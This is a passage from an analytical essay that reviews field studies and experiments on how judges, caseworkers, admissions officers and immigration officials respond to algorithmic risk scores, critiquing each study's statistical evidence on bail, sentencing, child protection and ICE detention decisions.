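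Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool had modest effects, mostly on low-risk reports. Staff accepted these reports about 14 percentage points less often when they consulted the score, or 9 points less often after the fullest set of adjustments. Haim and Vaithianathan also report a shift from formal investigation to informal assessment, but this result depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, formal investigations of low-risk reports were 16 points less common when staff used the tool, and only about 1 point less common with all of them. There was no clear change for high-risk reports.

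Supervisors chose whether to consult the score, so these comparisons may partly reflect which cases made them want to look. They did not choose whether the score was available, and a second analysis compared decisions on that basis. When the score was available, teams accepted the very lowest-risk reports at a rate about 4 percentage points lower, but the margin of error included zero.

Haim and Vaithianathan also looked at the cut-offs between colours and found no change in staff decisions at most of them. Where orange turned to red, staff accepted more reports and opened more formal investigations, as expected if they took red as a recommendation. But where the risk label changed from "very low" to "low", they accepted fewer reports, which makes no sense as a response to a warning. With four cut-offs and two outcomes to test, one or two odd results are not surprising.

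Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were strongest in the first months and then weakened, but they give no table of estimates by period. Meanwhile, staff consulted the tool more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned from its predictions or come to disregard them. Learning would be a problem for the study's design, because the same people sign up for morning and afternoon meetings and would carry what they had learned from one to the other. Haim and Vaithianathan reply that staff used the tool too rarely, over too short a period, to learn much from it. That may be right, but if so, learning doesn't explain well why the effects weakened.

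### Two scores for the same college applicant

Randomising the content of the advice gives firmer evidence. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in 2022. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests and wanted a score to help admissions officers decide where to focus.

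Despite the title, the officers saw no statement of uncertainty. The researchers built two models of the same kind, one trained on a single year of past admissions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate (AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on one test set) but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score, on a scale from 1 to 10, the officer would see. This design avoided the ethical problem of deliberately giving some applicants worse scores, because neither model was clearly better and the university could reasonably have used either score.

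Lee and colleagues measured what they call algorithmic sensitivity. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, it is:

sensitivity = P(admission when the officer sees the higher score) − P(admission when the officer sees the lower score)

A value of zero means that changing the score the officer sees does not change decisions on average. The measure can be calculated without knowing which applicants deserved a place, so it is useful in admissions, where there is no agreed right answer.

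Across 14,305 applicants, the sensitivity was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If officers had been following the scores, the effect should have grown with the gap between the models' scores, but it varied erratically. When the two-year model's score was four points higher, applicants did better with the higher score, but when it was five points higher, they did worse. There was also no consistent effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the best chance of admission.

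The experiment also shows why agreement between scores and decisions can mislead. Admission rates rose steadily with the score on the officer's screen, but the models had learned to predict the university's own decisions, so the same pattern would have appeared if every officer had covered up the score. The pattern therefore doesn't justify Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the scores were consequential inputs.

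The sensitivity of 0.42 percentage points is small, and Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of the applicants in this comparison got in, so an effect of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment rules out mechanical deference, under which a gap that averaged two points on the scale would have had a large effect, but it doesn't rule out an influence that some applicants would care about very much.

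Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers gave the scores little weight or relied on them while treating a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Every officer also saw a score for every applicant, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing one score rather than another, not the effect of having a score at all. The university offered the scores partly to help officers prioritise their reading. If a 6 and an 8 both led an officer to look again at a file she would otherwise have skimmed, the tool changed her work without affecting the sensitivity.

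### Why effects fade

In Kentucky and in the county with morning scores, the reported effects weakened over time. Lee and colleagues note that judges in Virginia also used risk scores less over the years when sentencing. The possible reasons for these declines have different implications for whether the tool is still worth having.

The simplest explanation is that the novelty wears off. A supervisor may reconsider when a score contradicts her judgement if the tool is new and her colleagues are discussing it, but by the hundredth case she may pay the score less attention. Haim and Vaithianathan favour something like this explanation.

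Management support may also weaken. An agency usually launches a tool with training and attention from senior staff, who then move on. None of these studies measured whether this happened, but the county had told supervisors to run their meetings exactly as before, with the score as additional information, so there was little to sustain a new practice. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma in which advice tends to lose its effect if staff may freely ignore it, but enforcing it takes away the discretion the agency meant to preserve.

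If staff learn from the tool, its measured effect can shrink even though their decisions remain changed. A caseworker who has seen 200 scores may know which families the tool will rate as low risk, and close those reports whether or not she sees the score. The tool has then succeeded in changing her decisions, but comparing cases decided with and without it no longer detects the change.

Users can also lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes. Wang and Baiocchi model this as alert fatigue, in which each visible error makes the user a little less likely to follow the next recommendation. This effect requires fast feedback. In bail cases, judges learn of mistaken releases but not of mistaken detentions (the selective labels problem), so their trust in recommendations to release could decline even if the tool makes both kinds of error equally often.

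Finally, the circumstances may change. The people coming before the court may be different, or the tool may have become less accurate, a possibility that Haim and Vaithianathan raise because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Wang and Baiocchi's comparisons suggest how to tell these explanations apart. An institution would need to hide the tool from some experienced users and give it to some people who have never had it:

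| Explanation | Experienced users with the tool | Experienced users when it is hidden | People using it for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or lost trust | Drift back to their old decisions | Make their old decisions | Respond as strongly as the first users did |
| Learning | Keep the new decisions | Keep most of the new decisions | Respond as strongly as the first users did |
| Weaker management support or changed circumstances | Drift back to their old decisions | Make their old decisions | Respond weakly |

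Real results will be less clear, because several of these things can happen at once and newcomers hear what their colleagues think of the tool. A novelty effect and a loss of trust also look alike in the table. Interviews can help distinguish them, as can checking whether agreement falls after errors the user could see.

An institution that cannot run such a trial can at least hide the score in a small random share of cases for as long as it uses the tool, and compare those cases with the rest every few months. It should start on the first day, before anyone can learn from the scores, and keep some staff or offices without the tool for as long as it reasonably can.

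## Measuring whether the changed decisions are better

A court that hides the score in a random share of cases can find out how many orders the score changes. It is harder to tell whether the changes are improvements, partly because that depends on what the court counts as better.

### Choosing a yardstick

Suppose that a bail score leads judges to detain 40 more defendants in every 1,000, and that 6 of the 40 would have committed a crime if released. The judges' decisions are now better at preventing harm, because there are 6 fewer crimes, but less accurate, because the judges were right about 6 people and wrong about 34. The change saves money only if the 40 jail places cost less than the crimes would have. If most of the 40 belong to one racial group, and judges released other defendants with similar records, the score has also made treatment less equal.

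Some decisions are also unlawful regardless of their results. At the Colorado child protection agency that Grimon and Mills (2026) studied in *Better Together?*, staff have to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history with the agency. They should not investigate a family with a very high score if the reported conduct is not abuse or neglect under state law. A researcher who counted only hospital visits would miss violations of either rule.

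Accuracy is the easiest measure to calculate, and it seems natural for a tool that makes predictions. But a plain error rate gives the same weight to a needless month in jail as to a robbery, and few people would consider the two equally bad.

A score can change both people's estimate of risk and how much weight they give it. Green and Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), where 2,140 lay participants made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans. In the pretrial task, the score made participants react more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, participants became more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. These shifts worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions.

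For example, an official might normally lend to anyone with less than a 30% chance of default. A score may correct her estimate for one applicant from 35% to 25%, which should get him the loan. But if seeing a risk figure on every file also makes her more cautious, and she lowers her limit to 20%, she would still refuse him even though her prediction had improved. Her limit would have changed without anyone deciding that the government should lend less. This shift may be smaller in real offices, because professionals have training and legal rules that Green and Chen's participants lacked, but an evaluation that measured only predictions would not detect it.

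### Outcomes that nobody observes

The selective labels problem limits what any of these yardsticks can measure. If judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 90 of those released before trial, the rearrest rate is 15%. If the judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 9% (90 in 1,000), if none of the other 400 would have been rearrested, to 49% (490 in 1,000), if all of them would have been. The court's records can't narrow that range because they don't show what the 400 would have done if released.

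The judges presumably had reasons for detaining the 400, and some of those reasons came up in the courtroom and were never recorded in a database. The 15% rate may therefore not apply to them, and neither may the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. Claims that a tool would do better than judges have the same problem, because nobody knows what defendants would have done if the tool would have released them but the judges detained them.

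Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how randomising access to the advice gets around part of the problem. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, with invented figures:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, and arrested again | 90 | 95 |
| Released, and not arrested again | 510 | 555 |
| Detained | 400 | 350 |

Defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, so about the same number in each, N, would have stayed out of trouble if released. Without the score, the judges released 510 of these people and needlessly detained the other N − 510. With the score, they released 555 and needlessly detained N − 555. N is unknown, but it cancels when we subtract one figure from the other, so the score spared 45 people a needless detention. It also led to 5 more releases that ended in an arrest.

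Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the two mistakes are. If a mistaken release counts as 1 and a needless detention as w:

change in weighted errors = 5 − 45 × w

If a mistaken release and a needless detention count the same, the judges made 40 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with the score than without it. Someone who thinks a mistaken release is more than nine times as bad as a needless detention should prefer the judges without the score. The method can measure only the difference in errors, not the total number with or without the score.

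The method also requires the score to affect defendants only through the judge's order. If a judge tells a man that he was scored as dangerous, and this changes his behavior, the comparison is no longer valid. A more serious limitation is that the method classifies an order as right or wrong according to what the defendant would have done if released without paying. If a man would commit a crime after release on a signature bond, a cash bond counts as the right order, even if he pays it and commits the crime anyway.

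### One judge in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County trial. An earlier version of the paper gives the counts, including the recommendations that the judge did not see:

| Recommendation and order | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and ordered | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bond ordered | 89 | 70 |
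| Cash bond recommended, signature bond ordered | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bond recommended and ordered | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Both columns contain 705 signature bonds, but agreement rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The printout evidently moved some orders towards cash bail and about as many away from it.

The changes did not make the judge's orders detectably more accurate. With new crime as the outcome measure, the printout made no statistically significant difference to the overall error rate, to needless cash bonds or to signature bonds that were followed by a new offence. The same was true separately for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

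Ben-Michael and colleagues call these estimates relatively precise, but they are too imprecise to show that the printout was useless. A rough calculation from the counts above, and from the quarter of defendants who had a new offence, gives the difference in error rates a margin of about 7 points either way. If the printout only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about 6 orders in 100. Even if every change was for the better, the error rate would have fallen by about 6 points, which the trial could easily have failed to detect. The trial does make a large improvement unlikely, but the size of the change in orders already did.

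The comparison with the score alone is harder, because no defendant in the trial had his bond set by the PSA. It has to rely on the cases in which the judge's order differed from the recommendation. In the first column, the judge released 195 defendants on a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash, and their later behaviour is on record. If, for illustration, 65 of them had a new offence and 130 did not, following the PSA alone would have added 130 needless cash bonds. In another 89 cases the judge required cash when the PSA recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. Even if all 89 would have behaved perfectly, following the PSA would have removed only 89 needless cash bonds, so the net increase would be at least 41. Mistaken releases could have risen or fallen, since following the PSA would have prevented 65 and added between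 0 and 89.

The PSA alone would have produced significantly more needless cash bonds than the judge, with no clear difference in mistaken releases. Across all defendants, the judge's decisions are clearly better only if a needless cash bond is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new offence. Below that ratio, neither is clearly better. The paper's summary that replacing the judge would make decisions worse therefore depends on how the reader weighs the two errors. Among non-white defendants, the judge made significantly fewer errors even when both errors were weighted equally.

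Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose the bond. It too was harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about newer models, or about a model given the affidavit and the lawyers' arguments.

The largest limitation is that all the orders came from one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out. The 1,891 cases make the estimate for this judge more reliable but don't show how another judge would respond, and studies of bail judges find that the quality of their overrides varies. The data are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. They also searched for a rule that would show the printout only where it helped this judge. The best rule showed it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag,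 and lowered the error rate by about 1 point.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its statewide guidelines for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as drug offences, theft and fraud. The state wanted to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but incarceration did not fall and there was no detectable gain in public safety.

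In Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper of the same title, defendants who scored just low enough to get a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who scored just above the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave the alternative to fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for it.

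Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing the change in outcomes for defendants whose offences made them eligible for a score with the change for defendants whose offences did not. Total incarceration of eligible defendants stayed the same, but sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. If the scores had helped judges identify the more dangerous people, these changes in sentence length should have reduced crime.

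Using the scores apparently did not reduce reoffending. In the *Online Appendix* (2023), the share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points after the change, from a base of about 19%. The standard error was 0.5, which gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.8. With six or eight years of data instead of four, the rise was about 1 point and just statistically significant, though it nearly disappeared with one alternative comparison group. These figures don't establish that the scores increased crime, but they make a reduction as large as simulations had predicted unlikely. In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Stevenson and Doleac cite, an algorithm making pretrial detention decisions cut crime by up to 24% without putting more people in jail.

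Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of the disappointing result to age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges were often lenient with them anyway. According to the working paper, the scores raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%, both relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, these relative increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

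The tool also predicted poorly, with an AUC of 0.58, barely better than chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a more elaborate model with more data, including race, and reached only 0.59. They explain in the appendix that people convicted of similar minor offences are hard to tell apart. Even if judges had followed such a weak tool faithfully, moving prison places from low scorers to high scorers would probably not have prevented much crime. The weak predictions may therefore be as important an explanation as the judges' leniency.

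Judges who had the score in front of them still gave young defendants sentences about a quarter shorter than those of older defendants with the same score. If they did so because they underestimated how often 20-year-olds reoffend, this was a mistake that the score should have corrected. More likely, they accepted the prediction but thought other things mattered too. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A sentence is partly a punishment for a past act, so a judge who knows that a young man is likely to reoffend may still reasonably think that he deserves less time.

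That defence does not explain why the judges locked up so many people whom the tool rated as low risk, the practice the state had set out to change. It also does not explain the appendix's finding that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same risk score, the same recommended sentence under the guidelines and the same judge. The discretion that let judges act on a defensible view about youth also allowed this disparity. The scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but the disparity grew in the courts that responded to them most.

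Unless an institution distinguishes values from mistakes, every lenient sentence looks like a failure to follow the tool. It can do this by asking decision-makers to write down their own estimate of the risk before they see the score. A judge who estimates a young defendant's risk accurately and still gives a short sentence has weighed risk against something else, such as the defendant's youth, while a judge whose estimate is far too low has made a prediction error. A legislature that agrees youth should count could also build that into the recommendations by setting a separate cut-off for defendants under 23.

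Virginia designed its separate score for sex offenders to permit longer sentences for those at high risk. Sentences just above the cut-off were 34% longer, but sentences for sex offenders as a whole became shorter after the score was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame if a person they had treated leniently reoffended. If so, the score changed judges' decisions by giving them a justification they needed for leniency.

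### Child protection in Colorado

Researchers can use hospital records to avoid the problem of selective labels in child protection. An agency learns of abuse mainly in the families it investigates, but hospitals record a child's broken arm whether or not the agency investigated. Grimon and Mills used such records to test a risk score in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022.

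Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score for each child. The score ranked the child's risk of removal from home from 1 to 20 without taking the new report into account, much like the score Haim and Vaithianathan studied. Its AUC was 0.76, and staff could already look up almost all the information behind it. They did not have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

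The analysis covers 4,681 children. It counts hospital visits from 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself send a child to the doctor. Grimon and Mills had specified six kinds of visit in advance. The intervals below follow from their estimates and standard errors:

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with access to the score | 95% interval |
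|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | −28% to +3% |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | −43% to +2% |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | −36% to +13% |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | −88% to +2% |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | −82% to +12% |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | −71% to +40% |

The study's best-known result is a 21% fall in injuries (p = 0.068). The confidence intervals for this estimate and the other five all include zero. All six estimates point towards less harm, which is encouraging, but they are not independent because one visit can count towards several of them.

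Grimon and Mills therefore rely mainly on an index that combines the six. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to just below zero (p = 0.046). But they had not specified the index in advance, and a simple count of the visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.10). The clearest difference was among the most severely affected children. The share in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, a difference of about 20 children (p = 0.004), but they had not planned this comparison in advance either. The agency's records showed no significant change in repeat reports or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

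Overall, the evidence favours a real benefit but does not make it certain. The effect is large for a tool that left the number of investigations unchanged. An average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations adds up to 5 standard deviations over 100 children. If the tool had led teams to investigate one family instead of another in 10 of every 100 cases, or a third of all investigations, each switch would have had to reduce harm by 0.5 standard deviations. That is about the difference in harm between children whom the agency removed during the trial and all the others. A reduction that large is possible because serious harm is concentrated in a few children, but the result then depends heavily on what happened to them.

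#### How the score might have helped

The agency investigated about 30% of children, and the rate barely varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it, so the explanation is not that staff investigated more children with high scores. Many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have achieved little. Staff may have been choosing whom to investigate by expected benefit instead of by risk.

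Grimon and Mills propose that the score saved teams effort by summarising the family's history in a number, so they could spend their time on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. Three findings support this. Children whom the agency decided not to investigate came to less harm later if the team had seen the score (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, p about 0.07), which suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators, who were not given the scores themselves, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. The discussion notes also mentioned siblings and custody, or words such as "new" and "prior", about 4 percentage points more often when the team had the score.

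The injury finding is the most persuasive of these because it comes from a different source than the hospital data. The notes are weaker evidence, since a 4-point difference in the use of certain words is small and the notes vary widely in detail. The transcripts from Douglas County are therefore a better guide to what staff say about a score. Almost all the benefit came from difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the team talked for at least 15 minutes. This fits the idea that the score freed attention for harder questions.

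Seeing a score, whatever its value, might also have reminded teams to think about family history, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out. They do report that children did no better than the comparison group when a technical fault hid scores that teams should have seen. Teams in the comparison group also opened the tool and found no score, so the benefit probably did not come from checking the tool.

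#### Who benefited

The trial's evidence on equal treatment is weaker than its abstract suggests. Teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-risk children, while teams with the score investigated the two groups at similar rates. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison contained little more than 20 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Gaps in hospital-recorded harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed by half or more, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper included a highly significant joint result for the four gaps, which was caused by a software error, according to the February 2026 version.

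Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool cost about $280,000 over two years and saved the public $1.25 million. To estimate the saving, they treat the drop of 20 children in the worst 1% as 20 children who escaped maltreatment altogether. They acknowledge that many of these children had probably suffered some already, but calculate that the tool would pay for itself even at a quarter of the saving.

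#### Simulating the score alone

State law did not allow a group whose cases were decided by the score alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They took the children whose teams had not seen the score, ranked them by score, and imagined investigating the riskiest 30%. They used the child's real outcome when the simulated decision matched the team's. If only the team had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the score. If the child was investigated only in the simulation, they tried a range of assumptions about how much the investigation would have helped.

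Under plausible assumptions, staff with the score did better than this best case for the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that people and tool together would outperform automation is therefore stronger than the evidence on harm. Still, the agency has little reason to rely on the score alone if it cannot clearly beat the staff even with every doubt resolved in its favour. Relying on the score alone would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than staff chose to investigate without the score, with no sign that this would have made their children safer.

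A milder rule would require an investigation for every child above some score. Before staff had the tool, such a rule might have caught children they were missing. Among children with a score of 20 whom the agency did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above it when they could. Staff who could see the score had already achieved most of the gain that the rule could have offered.

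#### The connection to the developers

Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics also built this tool, and the trial is part of a research programme she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The Centre ran the software that assigned families to the two groups, and a coding error affected some assignments. Grimon and Mills excluded several hundred children because of problems like this, and found the remaining groups well matched on the characteristics they checked.

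Grimon and Mills did not develop the tool, they registered the trial in advance, and the hospital data came from the state's hospital association. These are good safeguards against a biased outcome measure, but they still leave researchers with choices to make afterwards, such as how to combine six kinds of hospital visit into an index. Some of the trial's most favourable results depend on such choices. A second trial with the index fixed beforehand would settle more than further analysis of this one. The closest existing study, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, tested a similar tool in another agency, but it cannot serve as a replication because, according to Grimon and Mills, Covid-19 and a different method of randomisation left it too weak to detect effects on the children.

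## Testing whether the score justifies a choice already made

A judge can innocently cite a score to justify a decision it did not change. She may have read the file carefully, concluded that the defendant was unlikely to offend, and mentioned his low score because it agreed with her view. To tell whether she used the score as cover, we need to know what she would have done if it had contradicted her.

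| Pattern | If she had no score | If the score contradicted her first view |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agreement | Same decision | She reconsiders, and sometimes changes the decision |
| Score as cover | Same decision | Same decision; she leaves the score out or explains it away |
| Selective adherence | Sometimes a different decision | Same decision; she explains the score away |
| Symbolic compliance | Same decision | Same decision; she records that she consulted the score |

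In selective adherence, unlike the other patterns, the score can change the decision. Suppose a judge distrusts a young defendant but isn't sure she has enough reason to detain him. If the score is high, she detains him, but if it were low, she would look for something the tool had missed. The score influences her only in the direction she was already leaning. Symbolic compliance happens when a rule requires staff to consult a score they consider useless. They open it, record that they have done so, and decide as they would have without it.

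A single ruling can't show which of these has happened. Researchers have tried asking judges, listening to staff discussions and running experiments.

### What judges say about citing scores

Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023, and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Few of the judges simply followed or rejected the scores. Most relied on a score when it helped with a problem they had and set it aside when it did not.

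Risk scores can help judges answer public criticism. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall said that judges sometimes used the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wants the defendant locked up, the judge can reply that the statute and the score guide the decision. In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by stating that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges often said that they were ruling "despite" it and briefly gave a moral assessment of the case.

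Judge Garcia overrode both high and low scores. She described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score whose case involved a high-capacity gun magazine. The tool did not count weapons, so in the second case she was using information it did not include, and advisory tools are supposed to allow that kind of override. The first override is harder to defend on those grounds because the tools in all four courts already included age and criminal history, so she was only giving those facts different weights.

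These examples don't fit very well with Esthappan's conclusion that judges used scores to justify harsh orders, because Judge Hall cited scores to defend leniency and Judge Garcia detained a man despite his score. The interviews better support the claim that judges feared blame. They dreaded releasing someone who would then hurt somebody, but did not similarly fear detaining a harmless person, because nobody would find out that he was harmless.

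Judge Hall's admission is candid, but he can't know what he would have ordered without the score. He may think he had already decided when in fact the score gave him the confidence to go through with it. The judges who agreed to talk may also differ from those who were not interviewed. Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure effects on release, and suggests that courtroom transcripts would be better for measuring them.

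### What child protection teams say when they see a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran the trial mentioned above. The meetings covered 207 reports of abuse or neglect. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score from 1 to 20 that, like those described earlier, did not factor in the new report.

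The teams first reviewed the family's history, then read the new report and discussed what to do. Those with access looked at the score only after that discussion. Their first view is therefore on record, so we can see whether they changed it after seeing the score.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a team saw the score. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After they saw a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty about a child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. The score was 20, and a caseworker said she was not comfortable leaving the report closed. The team alerted the colleagues responsible for the open case and proposed a joint investigation.

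When the score matched the decision, the team noted this and went on to the next family. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning such a score. Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the scale, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted the decision, they usually looked for faults in the tool, saying that it gave too much weight to old reports or to alcohol, or that it lacked information about the family's circumstances. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8 and learned that it was 15. The caseworker asked about the family's history, heard that it was not too bad, and stayed with 8.

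Some of the objections were sound. Teams defended four decisions to close a report by pointing out that social workers were already in contact with the family or that a parent had already been referred to a counsellor. Other objections were mistaken, since caseworkers often wrongly assumed that the tool used parents' criminal records. The most revealing objection was that the score didn't take the new report into account. That is true of every score the tool produces, including those the teams accepted without comment, so a team that raises this objection only against unwelcome scores is judging the tool by whether its scores match the team's own view.

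The transcripts are therefore good evidence that caseworkers treated scores selectively, but weaker evidence of how often scores changed decisions. Eiermann and colleagues do not give the number of reports for which teams had access to scores. If it was about 100, two changed decisions would be a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%. They also found no relationship between scores and decisions, which they took as confirmation that the scores did not lead teams to reconsider. But their margin of error is wide. By a rough calculation from their estimate, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from a sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1.

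The tool was also new, caseworkers had only three hours of training, and they knew that researchers were recording them. Caseworkers might respond differently to a more established tool. The transcripts also don't show changes that happened before anyone saw the score. For example, a team that expects a high score for a family with 29 earlier reports may already take that expected score into account during its discussion.

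In the trial by Grimon and Mills, by contrast, children came to less harm when teams had access to a score. Grimon and Mills attributed this to the score freeing the team's attention for the new allegation. That could happen without anyone visibly changing their mind, but only if the team saw the score early enough to affect the discussion, and in Douglas County teams saw it at the end. Grimon and Mills also studied a different county, and their sample of 4,681 children gave them a better chance of detecting small changes than 207 transcripts could. Their own estimates are uncertain, so the two results may not conflict much.

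### Experiments on selective adherence

In an experiment, researchers can keep the advice the same and change only whether it fits what people are likely to believe. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind in the Netherlands. Participants saw predictions of how well teachers would perform, then made hypothetical decisions about renewing their contracts. In a sample of 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow the advice when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so people may treat advice this way in general.

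The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the pattern. The civil servants had recently seen the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may instead be less prone to selective adherence than the public, or the earlier finding may have been a fluke.

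Some newer studies test for a broader form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI system's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgements.

Trusting advice more when it matches one's own view can be reasonable. Suppose that a caseworker's first view is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, both are right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, she is right in 63% of cases and the tool in 37%. If she can't tell which cases are which, she should trust the tool more when it agrees with her and keep her own view when it doesn't. If the tool were right 80% of the time and she were right 70%, she should follow the tool whenever they disagree. Preferring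 welcome advice is therefore a bias only if the preference is stronger than her record justifies, or if it depends on something irrelevant, such as a teacher's ethnicity. For this reason, the Dutch design is more informative than one that only compares trust in welcome and unwelcome advice.

### Changing the inputs or the tool

A person who wants a tool to support their decision can also change its inputs. Esthappan cites earlier research on court officers who adjusted their answers until the tool's output matched their own assessment, which researchers call "criteria tinkering". Agreement between the score and the decision is then meaningless, because the officer has fitted the score to the decision. Fixed scoring rules, like Arizona's rules for counting missed hearings, leave less room for this.

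An institution can do the same on a larger scale by changing the tool. The best-known case is the Risk Classification Assessment, which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses when deciding whether to detain immigrants. According to *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018), a 2009 government report recommended risk assessment as a remedy for excessive detention, and ICE introduced the tool nationwide in January 2013. It could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor.

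In 2017, ICE changed the software so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases then fell suddenly from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers could still release people against the software's recommendation, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

An ICE spokesman confirmed the change in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, but said the tool could still make recommendations about bond or leave the final decision to an officer. That does not explain why a tool for assessing individual risk should be unable to recommend release for anyone. The new version may still have distinguished between people in other ways, but a recommendation to detain was less informative than when the tool could also recommend release.

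*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* claims, based on New York-area data that ICE released under the Freedom of Information Act, that officers manipulated the tool. It describes the manipulation as subjecting low-risk immigrants to blanket detention, but detaining people despite a low risk rating is different from entering false information to get a high one. *Velesaca v. Decker* supports the account of blanket detention. In that case, a federal judge in 2020 found it likely that ICE's New York office was refusing release to almost everyone without properly considering their cases, and ordered it to stop. The ruling concerned how the office made decisions, so it doesn't show that officers falsified the tool's inputs.

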